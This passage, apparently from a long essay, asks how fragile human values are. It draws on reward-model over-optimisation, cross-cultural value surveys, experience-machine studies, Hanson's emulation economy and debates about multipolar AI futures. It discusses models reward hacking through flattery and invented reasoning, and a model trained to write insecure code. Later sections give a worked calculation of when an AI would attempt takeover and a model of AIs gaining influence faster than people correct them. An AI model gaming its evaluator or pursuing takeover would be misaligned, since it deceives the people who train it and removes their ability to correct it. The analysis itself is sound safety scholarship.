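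The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) connects this phenomenon with over-optimisation and hypothesises that strong optimisation pushes a model towards whatever its evaluator can't detect. Padding, flattery and invented reasoning would then tend to appear together, since all of them raise the score without improving the answer. This explanation is plausible, but someone would still have to show that the same process changes a model's wider values as well as its answering habits.

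If values do come in bundles, descendants who lost one might lose several, and the case for fragility is stronger than it looks when we consider values one at a time. But bundling could also protect values. A mind brought up on thousands of examples of kindness might acquire fairness and honesty too, without being taught either. Deliberately writing insecure code for people who trust you is also more than a slight change in values. A better test of Grace's view would train a model to care a little less about punctuality, say, and then ask it several hundred questions about loyalty, cruelty and art. If only its answers about punctuality changed, that would support her view.

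### Whose judgement the judges copy

In nearly all the over-optimisation experiments on language models, the "true" standard is also a learned approximation of human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a language model directly on their "true" standard because they found that, with enough optimisation, the language model could exploit it too. So the experiments measure how far one approximation of human judgement differs from another, and real human judgement might differ from both.

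Human raters make mistakes as well. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, because that satisfied the people watching. Votes on Reddit stories are an even rougher guide, since a voter may have read one story in a hurry and never opened the other. Neither ratings nor votes are the same as anyone's values on reflection. A model that departed from them might be wrong, or it might be closer to what the raters would endorse if they had longer to think.

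More ratings wouldn't necessarily fix this. People disagree about whether it is good to create extra happy people, and about whether sparing an enormous number of people a speck of dust in the eye could justify torturing one person. Learning values from human choices requires an assumption about which choices are mistakes, and different assumptions could lead to very different futures. Experiments with reward models can't show which assumption is right, because the people running them start by treating a particular set of judgements as correct.

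The searches in these experiments are also tiny compared with those Yudkowsky has in mind. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers amounts to halving the options about 16 times. Specifying a single page of text takes thousands of halvings, and deciding how to arrange the matter in a galaxy would take far more. But people who live by slightly unusual values and pick the best of a few options each day may never search as hard as the language models did.

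## What people value, how much they differ and what they would give up

People differ in how much they care about novelty, pleasure and truth, and researchers can ask them how their lives are going and which values they would trade for others. This is the closest thing we have to a natural test of Yudkowsky's claims about imaginary minds. But psychologists designed most of the large surveys to compare cultures, so we need to be careful when applying the results to the fragility of value.

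### A common order of priorities

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) looked for what cultures have in common. People rated 56 or 57 values, such as honesty and wealth, as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The researchers grouped 45 of the values into ten types and averaged the ratings for each type. Their data came from representative or nearly representative samples of adults in 13 countries, about 14,000 teachers in 56 countries, and about 19,000 students in 54 countries.

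| Type of value | Adults | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (helping and being loyal to people close to you) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction (thinking and choosing for yourself) | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism (justice and equality for everyone) | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism (pleasure and enjoying life) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
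| Stimulation (novelty and excitement) | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The average correlation between one country's ratings and those of all the others was about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. The main exceptions were the black African samples, in which people put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. Some of the African data were unreliable, but the results were very similar across the African countries, so the different ranking seems to be real.

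Schwartz and Bardi say that ratings on this questionnaire correlate with behaviour in the expected ways, including how people vote, what they study and whether they cooperate. This is their answer to the objection that people may only claim to value benevolence.

The first row of the table is encouraging for anyone worried about sympathy. Novelty ranks much lower, but that doesn't mean people are indifferent to it, since they rate most values as at least somewhat important. If Yudkowsky is right that losing boredom would ruin the future, then most people put something indispensable near the bottom of their list. This is possible, since people also need breathable air, but few would name it as a guiding principle in their lives.

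High correlations can also hide the loss of a single value. Suppose a culture shared the adults' order exactly but had no interest in novelty, so that stimulation fell from eighth place to last. Its rank correlation with the adults would still be about 0.96, as high as the correlation between the students' order and the adults'. If benevolence fell from first place to last, the correlation would drop to about 0.45. A survey like this could therefore easily miss the loss of interest in novelty, though it would show the loss of kindness. It would also miss the loss of consciousness, because its list of values doesn't include being conscious.

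In *Whence differences in value priorities?* (2011), Fischer and Schwartz tested whether culture determines values. If it did, people in one country should mostly agree with each other and disagree with people elsewhere. They used three datasets that measured values differently: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries, and only conformity values seemed to be shared within each culture.

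The order also appears early in life. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* describes 3,088 children aged seven to eleven in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand, whose priorities already resembled those of adults. But children could have learned these priorities from adults by age seven, and the six countries are fairly similar.

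Schwartz and Bardi suggest that so many societies rank values similarly because parents and leaders encourage the values that help groups survive. In their account, a group survives only if its members cooperate, work hard and get some of what they want for themselves. This explanation should worry people who hope descendants will keep the same order. Human babies need years of care from people who love them. Descendants who could quickly copy an adult mind would not need that care, so they would lose one reason for putting benevolence first.

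### What changed after 1981

In the World Values Survey, by contrast, countries' values moved further apart on the whole. Hanson's *World Value Drift* discusses an analysis of 40 of the survey's questions, which 406,185 people in 76 countries answered between 1981 and 2022. The spread between countries' average answers grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 94% on prostitution, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. Rich Western countries moved towards individual freedom, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

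The share of Australians who chose obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its latest, while the share of Pakistanis who did so rose from 32% to 49%.

These results conflict less with Schwartz's than they seem to, because the questions differ. Schwartz asked about broad aims such as loyalty, whereas the answers that diverged most here were about particular rules. A Swede and a Pakistani could both put benevolence first and still disagree about whether a kind parent insists on obedience. Changes in rules like these may even be what Yudkowsky hopes for, if people made them by applying standards of fairness that they already held. We can't learn from the survey whether they did, because it records people's beliefs but not how they came to hold them.

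### How plastic are people?

Grace and Hanson disagreed about how much core human values have changed in a recorded conversation, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Grace thinks that instrumental values change a lot but that core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed little. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that the main lesson of anthropology is how extremely varied human values can be.

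Hanson's written position is more moderate. In *How Plastic Are Values?*, he says preferences are "surprisingly plastic" but not completely so. His evidence comes from a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Chili peppers activate a pain channel in the mouth, yet about a quarter of the world's adults eat them routinely. Children learn to like chili without being forced, because they want to be like people they admire. Runners enjoy an effort that most people find painful. In one experiment, people who saw someone else report little pain from electric shocks had steadier heart rates, so the example affected their physical response as well as what they said.

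Hanson concludes that we should worry less about whether future people will be happy, since their culture can teach them to like whatever their world requires. But the chili example also supports Grace's view, because the source of the children's pleasure changes while they still want to enjoy their food and be like other people. Grace makes the same distinction when she says that she wouldn't mind liking different foods but would mind losing the value of having food that she likes.

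I think Hanson's best reply would be that nobody knows where to draw that line. He asks whether it would matter if a favourite song disappeared but people still liked hip hop, if hip hop disappeared but people still liked music, or if music disappeared but people had something equally difficult and expressive. Describing the value more broadly at each step makes it look more permanent but leaves more of the future unspecified. In almost any history of human values, the songs will change greatly while "something like music" stays much the same.

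Happiness is a poor example for Grace to use, because Schwartz and Bardi found unusually low agreement about pleasure. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) studied happiness more directly in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, asking about 13,000 people in 49 countries how far an ideal or perfect person would agree with statements about being satisfied with life. While 97% thought the ideal was to be at least a little happy, only about 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the maximum themselves and didn't want to be any happier.

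Countries differed a great deal. In Germany, 86% of people thought the ideal was to be at least "very happy", while in Bhutan 81.5% set it lower. On a nine-point scale, the average ideal was 7.45 in north-western Europe and 6.51 elsewhere. But satisfaction is not quite the happiness Grace had in mind. Krys and colleagues note that being satisfied can conflict with the Japanese ideal of constant self-improvement, and someone with that ideal might still enjoy each day enormously.

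Nearly everyone wants some happiness, as Grace would expect, but people disagree about how much is enough. This disagreement, like the one between classical and negative utilitarians, would matter mainly if one side could redesign a galaxy. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible would then keep creating it long after someone who wants a moderate amount had turned to something else, such as harmony or spiritual life.

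Hanson's *Old Folks See Culture Change* raises a harder problem for the idea of a stable core. He lists changes he has seen in his lifetime, including the decline of religion and patriotism, later marriage, and parents giving their children much more attention. If people fit standard decision theory, in which evidence never corrects a terminal value, these were only changes in subgoals, and some deeper value must have stayed the same. He suggests one candidate, the wish to be respected by the people around us.

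Suppose he is right about that. The deepest human value would then be extremely stable, and it would protect very little, because people would come to admire cruelty if prestigious people did. To reassure anyone about descendants, the stable part of human values has to include some of the things that make a future good. (One of Hanson's readers doubts that people have a deepest value at all, and regards "beliefs" and "values" as rough summaries of how we behave.)

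### People who seldom get bored

In *Values that Underlie and Undermine Well-Being*, Sortheix and Schwartz (2017) used representative samples from up to 32 countries, totaling 121,495 people. Those who gave more importance to openness to change, a group of values that includes novelty and independence, reported higher satisfaction and less depression. The link was stronger in less egalitarian cultures. This looks like mild support for Yudkowsky, because it suggests that people who care less about novelty live worse lives. But the benefit might come from independence rather than novelty, or contentment might make people more adventurous.

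Research on boredom itself points the other way. Richard Farmer and Norman Sundberg published a questionnaire in 1986 that measures how easily people get bored. People with low scores tended to report being less lonely, less depressed and more satisfied with their lives.

The two findings are compatible, because wanting novelty and being miserable without it are different traits. A keen birdwatcher can want to see a new species every week and still be content on an afternoon without one. But neither study followed people who had no taste for novelty.

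Yudkowsky wonders whether people tolerate repetition better as they get older because they have less time left to use any new discovery. The teachers in Schwartz and Bardi's samples did give novelty less importance than the students did, but the two groups differ in more than age. One commenter in their sixties reported instead that boredom had become harder to bear and good new things harder to find.

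That comment appeared under *In Praise of Boredom*, where Hanson's suggestion that many people want new things mainly for status started a long exchange about how much repetition people enjoy. One reader pointed out that pleasures recover with time. Strawberries every six months may never be as good as the first ones, but they needn't keep getting worse. Another contrasted people who happily play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have each new Final Fantasy, a series of long adventure games. This reader asked whether, if a future AI shared out resources, the Final Fantasy players would deserve a larger share because their fun uses more energy.

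One reply to Hanson suggested that people value novelty more when they think about life in the abstract than when they choose what to do today. For example, someone might be horrified by the idea of repeating the same year forever, yet still order their usual lunch. Surveys could test this. If it is true, a survey about guiding principles and a diary of what people did would give different answers about how much they value novelty, and it isn't obvious which we should use to judge a future.

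A deeper problem with asking people how satisfied they are is that their answers can't show whether variety matters for its own sake. The mind Yudkowsky imagines replaying one experience forever would report no loss, just as descendants engineered to be content with mediocre lives would.

### Would you plug in?

The experience machine is a more direct test, because people have to choose between pleasant feelings and real events. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 version, you float in a tank with electrodes in your brain and believe your experiences are real. Dan Weijers asked students a version of Nozick's question, and 84% said they wouldn't connect, according to his 2014 paper.

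This seems to show that most people care about reality for its own sake, but most people also dislike giving up what they already have, which in Nozick's story is the real world. Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in a 2010 paper. In his version, a stranger tells you that you have been in an experience machine all along, by mistake, and asks whether you want to leave. He gave different groups of students different accounts of the life outside.

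| Life outside the machine | Would stay in | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| Not described, except that it is unlike your present life | 46% | 54% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

The groups were too small for the difference between the last two rows to be meaningful. Still, if people cared only about contact with reality, nearly everyone would have left in every case.

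We can use the two studies to roughly estimate how much attachment to the status quo matters. Suppose some people always choose reality (R), some always choose the machine (M), and the rest stay wherever they are (S). In Nozick's version, R and S both refuse to connect, so R + S = 84% and M = 16%. In De Brigard's version with no description, only R leave, so R = 54% and S = 30%. On these figures, just over half of people firmly prefer reality, and almost a third only keep what they have. The estimate is crude because the two studies used different students and different stories.

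Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether. In his version, a stranger has unknowingly spent half of his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had most of his best experiences in the machine. Participants were told to ignore the effects on his family and friends, and they split roughly evenly on which life would be better for him from now on.

Even dislike of the equipment seems to affect the answers. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported in 2018 that 29% of people would use Nozick's machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similar experiences. And 89% would take a pill that helped them function better in the real world. People were evidently willing to change themselves, especially if their lives stayed real.

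None of these choices shows how much worse people think an illusory life would be than a real one. Preferring the machine to prison shows only that they think prison is worse, and refusing to connect is consistent with Moore's milder verdict on the eternal illusion. Researchers could measure the difference by varying the length of each life. Someone who thinks 30 years in the machine are as good as 20 real years values a machine year at two thirds of a real one. If Yudkowsky's harsher verdict were common, many people would refuse to give up even one real year for 30 in the machine.

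The experiments also concern one person's life while other people carry on outside, whereas Yudkowsky's case of feelings that aren't about anything has nobody outside. Students who would plug in might be horrified if everyone did, and De Brigard's students might have stayed plugged in partly for the sake of friends they couldn't quite believe were unreal.

### What people want passed on

Surveys seldom ask which values people would want distant descendants to keep. The World Values Survey comes closest with its question about the qualities children should learn at home, such as obedience, independence and imagination. But parents have practical reasons for their answers. A mother may choose obedience because the road outside is dangerous, not because she wants her distant descendants to be obedient.

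In another of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine with a civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC filling the galaxy, though he wouldn't be very happy about it. He also thinks most people from the past would accept most of today's values on reflection. Hanson doubts this, saying it would upset them that we have stopped worshipping their gods, talk back to our elders and put romance before family duty.

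Mowshowitz's answer suggests a good survey question. Researchers could describe several civilisations, each of which cares much less than we do about one thing, and ask people which they would accept in exchange for a benefit such as doubling their descendants' lifespans. Some participants could discuss their answers for a few days before deciding, which would give some idea of their values on reflection. A ten-minute questionnaire can't do that. Participants might still misjudge a loss they had never experienced.

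### From a weak value to a missing one

People at the low end of ordinary variation are poor evidence about minds that lack a value completely. People who eat little salt are usually healthy, but nobody can live without any. Someone who scores very low on novelty still gets tired of a joke after hearing it fifty times.

Human values also tend to vary together. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (2022) describes 19 values that fall in the same order around a circle in all the groups combined, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. A person who cares little about novelty therefore usually cares more about a conflicting value, such as tradition. The minds Yudkowsky imagines lose one value while all the others stay the same. Human variation may never produce that combination, but descendants who got their values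 in some other way might well have it.

The distribution of power matters at least as much. Suppose one person in ten cares about music. A village of 200 people then has 20 music lovers, enough for a band and a small audience, and everyone else can enjoy the dances. But if one villager chosen at random controlled all the village's resources and used them only for what they personally cared about, there would be a 90% chance of no music, even though the villagers' values were the same. Almost everyone who has ever answered a values survey lives in something like the first village, where other people provide much of what each person doesn't think to want.

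## Competing emulated workers and the argument from all descendants

People's values have changed many times in history, and hardly anyone thinks each change destroyed nearly all the world's worth. Hanson infers from this that value can't be as fragile as Yudkowsky believes. If minds with slightly changed values held almost nothing of worth, ordinary cultural change would make the future nearly worthless even without AI.

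### Hanson's argument

*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson finds two main arguments in the book. The first is that we can infer little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from the selection or training that produced it. For example, nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream, artificial sweeteners or sex with contraception. So we can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful, and most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us. The second argument is that joyful minds are rare among possible minds, so training is unlikely to produce one.

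Neither argument depends on the minds being machines. Our great-grandchildren will also be shaped by selection and training in conditions we can't foresee, and together they will be far more powerful than the few of us still alive. By the same reasoning, they would turn out joyless and kill us. Hanson thinks the arguments therefore prove far too much. Either some step in the reasoning is wrong, or it needs another premise that is true of machines but not of great-grandchildren.

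Hanson has doubts about three of the steps. He suspects that joy and happiness are common among minds. He thinks past selection or training must give us some idea of what a mind will want later. He also questions whether all our influence has to come early, since people might have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward the behaviour they like.

The doubt about joy is only an impression, and it is hard to see how anyone could check it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could feel joy only if somebody carefully built it to.

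Falk Lieder, one of Hanson's readers, thinks a good scientist could have predicted the sweeteners. A mind with limited time needs quick ways to detect useful things, such as energy-rich food, and a crude detector will also respond to anything similar enough. Another reader, Erich Grunewald, replied that this reasoning works for sweeteners but not for peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasticism. Both could be right, because we may be able to predict that a mind's tastes will respond to the wrong things, and sometimes how, without being able to predict particular results such as chess.

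Hanson's argument counts against the broad claim that almost any small change in values is ruinous. It doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's modest claim that a few particular losses would be fatal, because no human culture has yet lost boredom, sympathy or consciousness.

### Whether human drift is different

The most common reply is that human biology limits how far culture can drift. Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, thinks biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and that an AI need not share them. Hanson sees no obvious limits to the values human culture can produce, and he expects AIs to start out in social roles close to ours. The surveys fit Garfinkel's view better, since much the same broad aims rank first in most countries, but they cover only people alive now.

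In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, Hanson argues that AIs will inherit much from us. He uses "genes" to mean anything that shapes a lineage's behaviour, including culture. He says developers are giving AIs our laughter, friendship, art, music and law, and the AIs will pass these on when they help to build better AIs. He adds that natural selection favours creatures who side with their descendants, however strange they are.

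That last point is about which instincts spread, and it doesn't show that the descendants' lives would be worth anything by human standards. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AIs will have values like ours from the fact that developers will train them to fit into the human economy. An employee can fit in well at a firm without caring about what it makes. The word "descendant" is also loose. One of Hanson's critics remarked that calling a computer virus our child wouldn't be a reason to treat it like one.

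Others accept the comparison with human descendants but say that AI will change faster. Hanson answers that human culture will soon change quickly too, and that he doesn't see why clock time should matter rather than how much the minds live through. Minds that run 1,000 times as fast as a human brain would live through 1,000 years, or 40 generations of 25 years each, in one calendar year. Their values might drift no faster per generation than ours do.

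But a human neighbour would see all 40 generations go by in a year. Hanson himself (2012), commenting on an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, argued that values change faster when a society's power grows faster, and that this growth has been accelerating. Lifespans have not shortened, so people live to see more change, and they increasingly share the world with younger, stronger people whose values they dislike. He replaced the machines with "descendants" in a passage where Muehlhauser and Salamon worried about machines, and found that the worry still made sense. On this account, clock time matters a great deal to anyone who still lives at the old speed, but much less to the worth of the world a million years from now, which depends on the values that the drift eventually produces.

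One can also accept the parallel between AI and human descendants and worry about both. Carlsmith supposes, for the sake of argument, that human values would drift until the future was worthless to us even on reflection. Anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to steer human drift as well as AI. Hanson likes to ask whether we're glad that the ancient Greeks didn't keep our values Greek. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, and beings who loved suffering would be glad of theirs. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad of our values after enough reflection. Perhaps we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks might have stayed horrified, and it is unclear why we should follow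 their example and let our descendants' values drift.

Hanson's main objection to steering is political. He compares people who want complete control over future values to totalitarians, and is wary of how much power they would need. Carlsmith shares some of this discomfort, but replies that steering needn't fix today's opinions in place, and that arranging for one sort of person to exist instead of another doesn't brainwash anybody.

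Garfinkel doubts that any generation has had much control over how society changed. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery and large states would follow. He thinks technology and economic competition explain most of the difference between societies in 10,000 BC and those in AD 1000, and that changes in values were partly a result of these forces. If he is right, people who want to protect what they value may have to control competition as well as what children learn.

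### Fragility between living people

The usual argument for fragility doesn't require the difference in values to be of any minimum size. As Carlsmith points out, it therefore applies to any two people, unless something about humans prevents it. Soares expects the first AIs to have messy minds whose final values depend on accidents in how they resolve their inner conflicts, and Carlsmith observes that this fairly describes people too.

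Selfishness makes the problem worse. If Bob wants pleasure and status for Bob, and Sally wants them for Sally, they could have identical temperaments and still want very different universes. Perhaps each would soon have enough and would use the remaining galaxies for something they both liked. But then, as Carlsmith says, we have to ask whether an AI's selfish wants could be satisfied in the same way.

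Carlsmith thinks we should be wary of judging people by what they would do with complete power. People with different values have been able to live together partly because laws, rivals and the need for other people's help have kept anyone from having that much power. We have therefore never had to find out what others would do with it. On this view, the danger comes as much from the balance of power as from anyone's values.

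### How an economy of emulations would work

Hanson's most detailed forecast, *The Age of Em* (2016), describes a world where power is spread among many emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. He assumes that engineers learn to make emulations before anyone understands brains well enough to redesign one, so owners can make only a limited set of small changes to the copies. He also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability at that point, which leaves plenty of work for emulations.

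Copying emulated workers pushes wages down. Suppose it costs $2 a day to run an emulated accountant whose work is worth $200 a day. Each extra copy earns a profit of $198 a day, so firms keep making copies and accounting gets cheaper until a day's work sells for little more than $2. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware once there are 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs and 1,000 useful small changes to choose from. A passage from the book, quoted by Econlib, adds the conditions that enough emulations agree to let firms copy them and that they don't organise to keep wages up.

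Low wages then select for hard workers. If 12 hours of work just pays for a day's hardware, an emulation that works for eight hours earns only two thirds of what it costs to run. Small differences also compound. Suppose two groups start at the same size, and one grows by an extra 1% in each round of copying because it spends less time on music. After 1,000 rounds, it will outnumber the other group by about 21,000 to one.

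Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Their members would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. He expects them to be clever, conscientious, agreeable and calm, and more often religious and married than people are now, because he thinks such people are more productive.

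### What would survive the competition

Hanson expects a typical emulation to work for perhaps 12 hours of each day it experiences. Most of the work would be done by "spurs", copies that start a task with all the original's memories and retire or end when the task is finished, often after about an hour. A reviewer in *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) objected that copies of humans may not want such short lives. Hanson replied that a culture can press people to accept whatever it needs from them. He thinks emulations would see the end of a spur less as a death than as a part of their life they don't remember.

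Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, says we shouldn't judge how the work would feel to emulations by imagining ourselves in the job. Their owners could adjust their moods directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and would choose whichever mood was most productive. This might be joyful eagerness, in which case the emulations could live in something like paradise, or it might be an anxious determination not to make mistakes. Bostrom cites surveys in which people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, but considers this little evidence of how emulations would feel. Cheerfulness may have evolved because it made people popular, and employers might have no use for it.

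Hanson is more hopeful, because productive people today tend to be happier. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), asks why owners wouldn't threaten their workers with pain. Hanson had already answered that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't, worked well under fear of execution. Hanson's evidence comes from workers who can leave, so it may not apply to emulations if they can't. Hanson also thinks owners would gain little extra profit from slavery when wages are so low, but this gives them no reason to treat workers kindly.

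Emulations' leisure would be brief but luxurious. Virtual scenery takes very little computing power, and both Hanson and Bostrom imagine emulations in beautiful surroundings, free from hunger and disease. Hanson also expects old emulations to retire and run at very slow speeds, which takes little computing power too. But Bostrom's point about mood also applies here, because a worker whose owner has made it anxious may not enjoy even beautiful surroundings.

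Hanson expects friendship to survive among emulated workers. He forecasts that firms would often copy whole teams, whose members would socialise and then retire or end together. He also expects romantic pairs to last, and friends to keep each friendship different from those between their other copies, as a sign of loyalty. He thinks the features of human minds that support social life are among the hardest to remove, because so much else depends on them. Bostrom, who makes no forecast about friendship, says most of us would find it terrible to work constantly and never see our loved ones again, but warns that a modified emulation might not feel the same way.

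The taste for novelty would probably weaken. Hanson expects emulations to care less than we do about travel and variety, buy a narrower range of products and, being older on average, prefer peace to excitement. He also thinks their interest in art might decline. This is a weaker taste for new things and not a missing one, so Yudkowsky's endless replay doesn't follow. (Whether selection would bring boredom back after it had gone is a different matter.)

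Spurs could still make a civilisation repetitive, something like the replay, without anyone's values changing. A clan might send a million copies of one accountant through nearly the same hour of work. None of them would be bored, because each would do it only once. But if a second copy of an experience adds much less than the first, as Yudkowsky's example suggests, most of those hours would add almost nothing to the worth of the future, even though every copy had kept the original's love of variety.

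Hanson and Bostrom differ most about consciousness. Hanson's emulations have very human-like experiences, and he thinks brains are too complicated to remove a large human capacity without breaking the rest. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested that engineers would cut out self-awareness, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain they could remove and leave everything else working. The reader replied that anyone able to emulate a brain would surely understand it much better than we do.

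Bostrom considers a longer period. Emulations might modify themselves step by step, or engineers might build new AIs based only loosely on the brain, and competition would favour whichever design did the work most cheaply. Pleasure and pain could disappear if an explicit list of goals motivated a mind more efficiently. In the worst case, the workers would not be conscious, which Bostrom says could eliminate almost all value from the future. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) describes another of Bostrom's scenarios, in which people hand over all their thinking to external programs that are not conscious. An accountant, for example, might hand over her arithmetic first, then her memory for clients, then her judgement. Each replacement would save money, and her customers would notice no difference.

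### How much weight the forecasts can bear

The argument about wages is the strongest part of Hanson's forecast because it depends only on cheap copying and open competition. He repeatedly applies standard results from economics and other sciences, and where he is unsure, he chooses either the most likely assumption or a simple one. Such a forecast can be right about most things and still be wrong as a whole. If it contained 20 independent details, each 80% likely, we should expect 16 to be true, but the chance that all 20 were true would be about 1%.

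Hanson's claims about the psychology of emulations are less secure. Caplan notes that Hanson often infers how emulations would behave from how humans usually behave, while also saying that firms would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of people. Caplan expects firms to pick humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, who would serve without complaint. In that case, we can't infer much about emulations' friendships from our own. Hanson could reply that productive people today tend to marry and get along with others, but an owner choosing from billions of people need not choose a typical productive person.

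The forecast's order of events now looks doubtful too. AI has advanced far since 2016, and nobody has emulated a human brain, so emulations seem unlikely to arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human ability. If other AI comes first, emulations may never do most of the work. The forecast would then be more useful as a model of how competition affects human values than as a prediction.

Hanson thinks the era of emulated workers might last only a year or two of calendar time, which is one or two thousand years for a typical emulation. He doesn't try to describe the very distant future, so he and Bostrom could both be right. Friendship and consciousness might survive the first thousand years of competition but disappear over the next million.

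Bostrom's scenarios are weaker evidence about what will happen. He says several times that he isn't claiming things would turn out badly, only that we don't know they wouldn't. But the scenarios do show that a future can become worthless without anybody making a mistake about values. The owners in them might like music and friendship as much as we do and still lose their business if they paid for workers who enjoyed these things.

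### Whether many agents are safer than one

Carlsmith is not convinced by the common feeling that value is less fragile in a multipolar future, where many agents with different values shape the outcome and none dominates. If one agent wants paperclips, another staples and another thumbtacks, they may trade and fight in complicated ways, but the universe still ends up full of office supplies. That might be better than paperclips alone, but perhaps not by much.

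Having many agents clearly helps if some of them share your values. An agent with your values might have a 1% chance of getting all resources, or might be guaranteed 1% of them. If worth is proportional to resources, both prospects are worth 0.01. If worth saturates so quickly that 1% of resources keeps 91% of it, as in the earlier example, the guaranteed share is worth 0.91 and the gamble is still worth about 0.01. This assumes that the other agents' projects are neither good nor bad. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Carlsmith considers a harder case, in which no agent has exactly your values, and says he hasn't seen a very strong argument that having many agents helps there.

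Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that when one mind's idea of the good takes effect directly, nothing outside that mind can correct it. Among many minds, he argued, each wants the others to be considerate, so they reward considerate behaviour and punish inconsiderate behaviour. He added that different points of view make it less likely that everyone will overlook something important. He concluded that value may be somewhat fragile but not extremely so, and that having more than one chance to get things right therefore helps a lot.

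This argument is persuasive for values that rivals have a reason to reward, such as honesty and cooperation, but less so for music. The emulation economy is a multipolar future, and competition there puts pressure on everything unprofitable. A single ruler with good values could devote vast resources to concerts that a thousand competing firms might be unable to spare any time for. Having many agents protects against one agent's mistakes, but it can also prevent all of them from acting on values they share.

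Matthew Barnett gave Carlsmith a different answer, based on respect for other people's autonomy. His example is one entirely selfish man and everyone else in the world. The others' values differ from his even on reflection, and together they are billions of times more powerful, so they could easily take all he has. In practice they usually let him keep his house and live as he likes, because of laws, moral norms and respect for their fellow humans. He gets a good life by his own standards, although almost nobody shares his aims. Barnett hopes that powerful AIs would treat humans the same way.

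If they did, value would be much less fragile for people with modest wants. But Barnett's selfish man lives among people who made those laws partly to protect themselves. Carlsmith thinks agents who hold nearly all the power and are indifferent to us would probably treat us badly, since we would have little to trade and no way to defend ourselves. He concludes that people with good values need enough power to protect those values, though they don't need to rule. The selfish man also cares only about his own life, while someone who wanted the whole galaxy to be full of joy would not be satisfied with a house in it.

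One of Carlsmith's readers objects that adding people with different values doesn't usually make us worse off. The world has about ten times as many people as it had a few centuries ago, so each of us has a smaller share of power, but few of us would prefer a world of 800 million. The reader allows that AIs might be different if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. Another reader doubts that they would form one. Clever people could in theory band together against everybody else, but they don't, because they have little else in common.

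Sharing power could also make conflict less likely. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0, and has no scruples about trying. If it expects humans to build a future worth only 0.01 by its standards, it will try for any chance of success above 1%. If humans' promises lead it to expect a future worth 0.9, it will try only when its chance is above 90%. Carlsmith therefore thinks fragility can matter for how the AI sees our future as well as how we see the AI's, because an AI that finds our ideal future worthless has more reason to prevent it. Promises help only if the AI believes them and its wants are modest enough for us to satisfy.

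### Correction against growing influence

Grace's hope for imperfect AIs depends on timing. If no AI takes over suddenly, people can keep changing the AIs they have and building new ones. The outcome then depends on whether people can correct the AIs' values faster than the AIs gain influence, and on how thorough the corrections are by the time AIs make most of the decisions.

In a simple model, the outcome depends heavily on how fast agents with slightly wrong values gain influence and how fast people correct those values. Suppose the agents start with 1% of all influence and double their share every year. They will have half of it after about five and a half years. If people halve the error in the agents' values every two years, about 14% of the error will remain at that point. If halving it takes ten years, about 68% will remain, and the people trying to correct it will be losing their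 power to do so. Now suppose the agents' share doubles every month, the rate at which Hanson expects the whole emulation economy to grow. They will have half of all influence in less than six months, and 85% of the error will remain even if people halve it every two years.

People could speed up the correction by handing it to fast minds, and then Hanson would be right that clock time hardly matters. But the fast minds would have to notice the error, and they might share it. Caplan makes a related point about ordinary humans, who would own much of the emulation economy and do little of the work. Emulations could live through thousands of years in one human year, so institutions that seem very safe on their timescale could still fail quickly on ours. Caplan estimates that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within one human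 year would be about 40%, which implies roughly 100 generations in that year.

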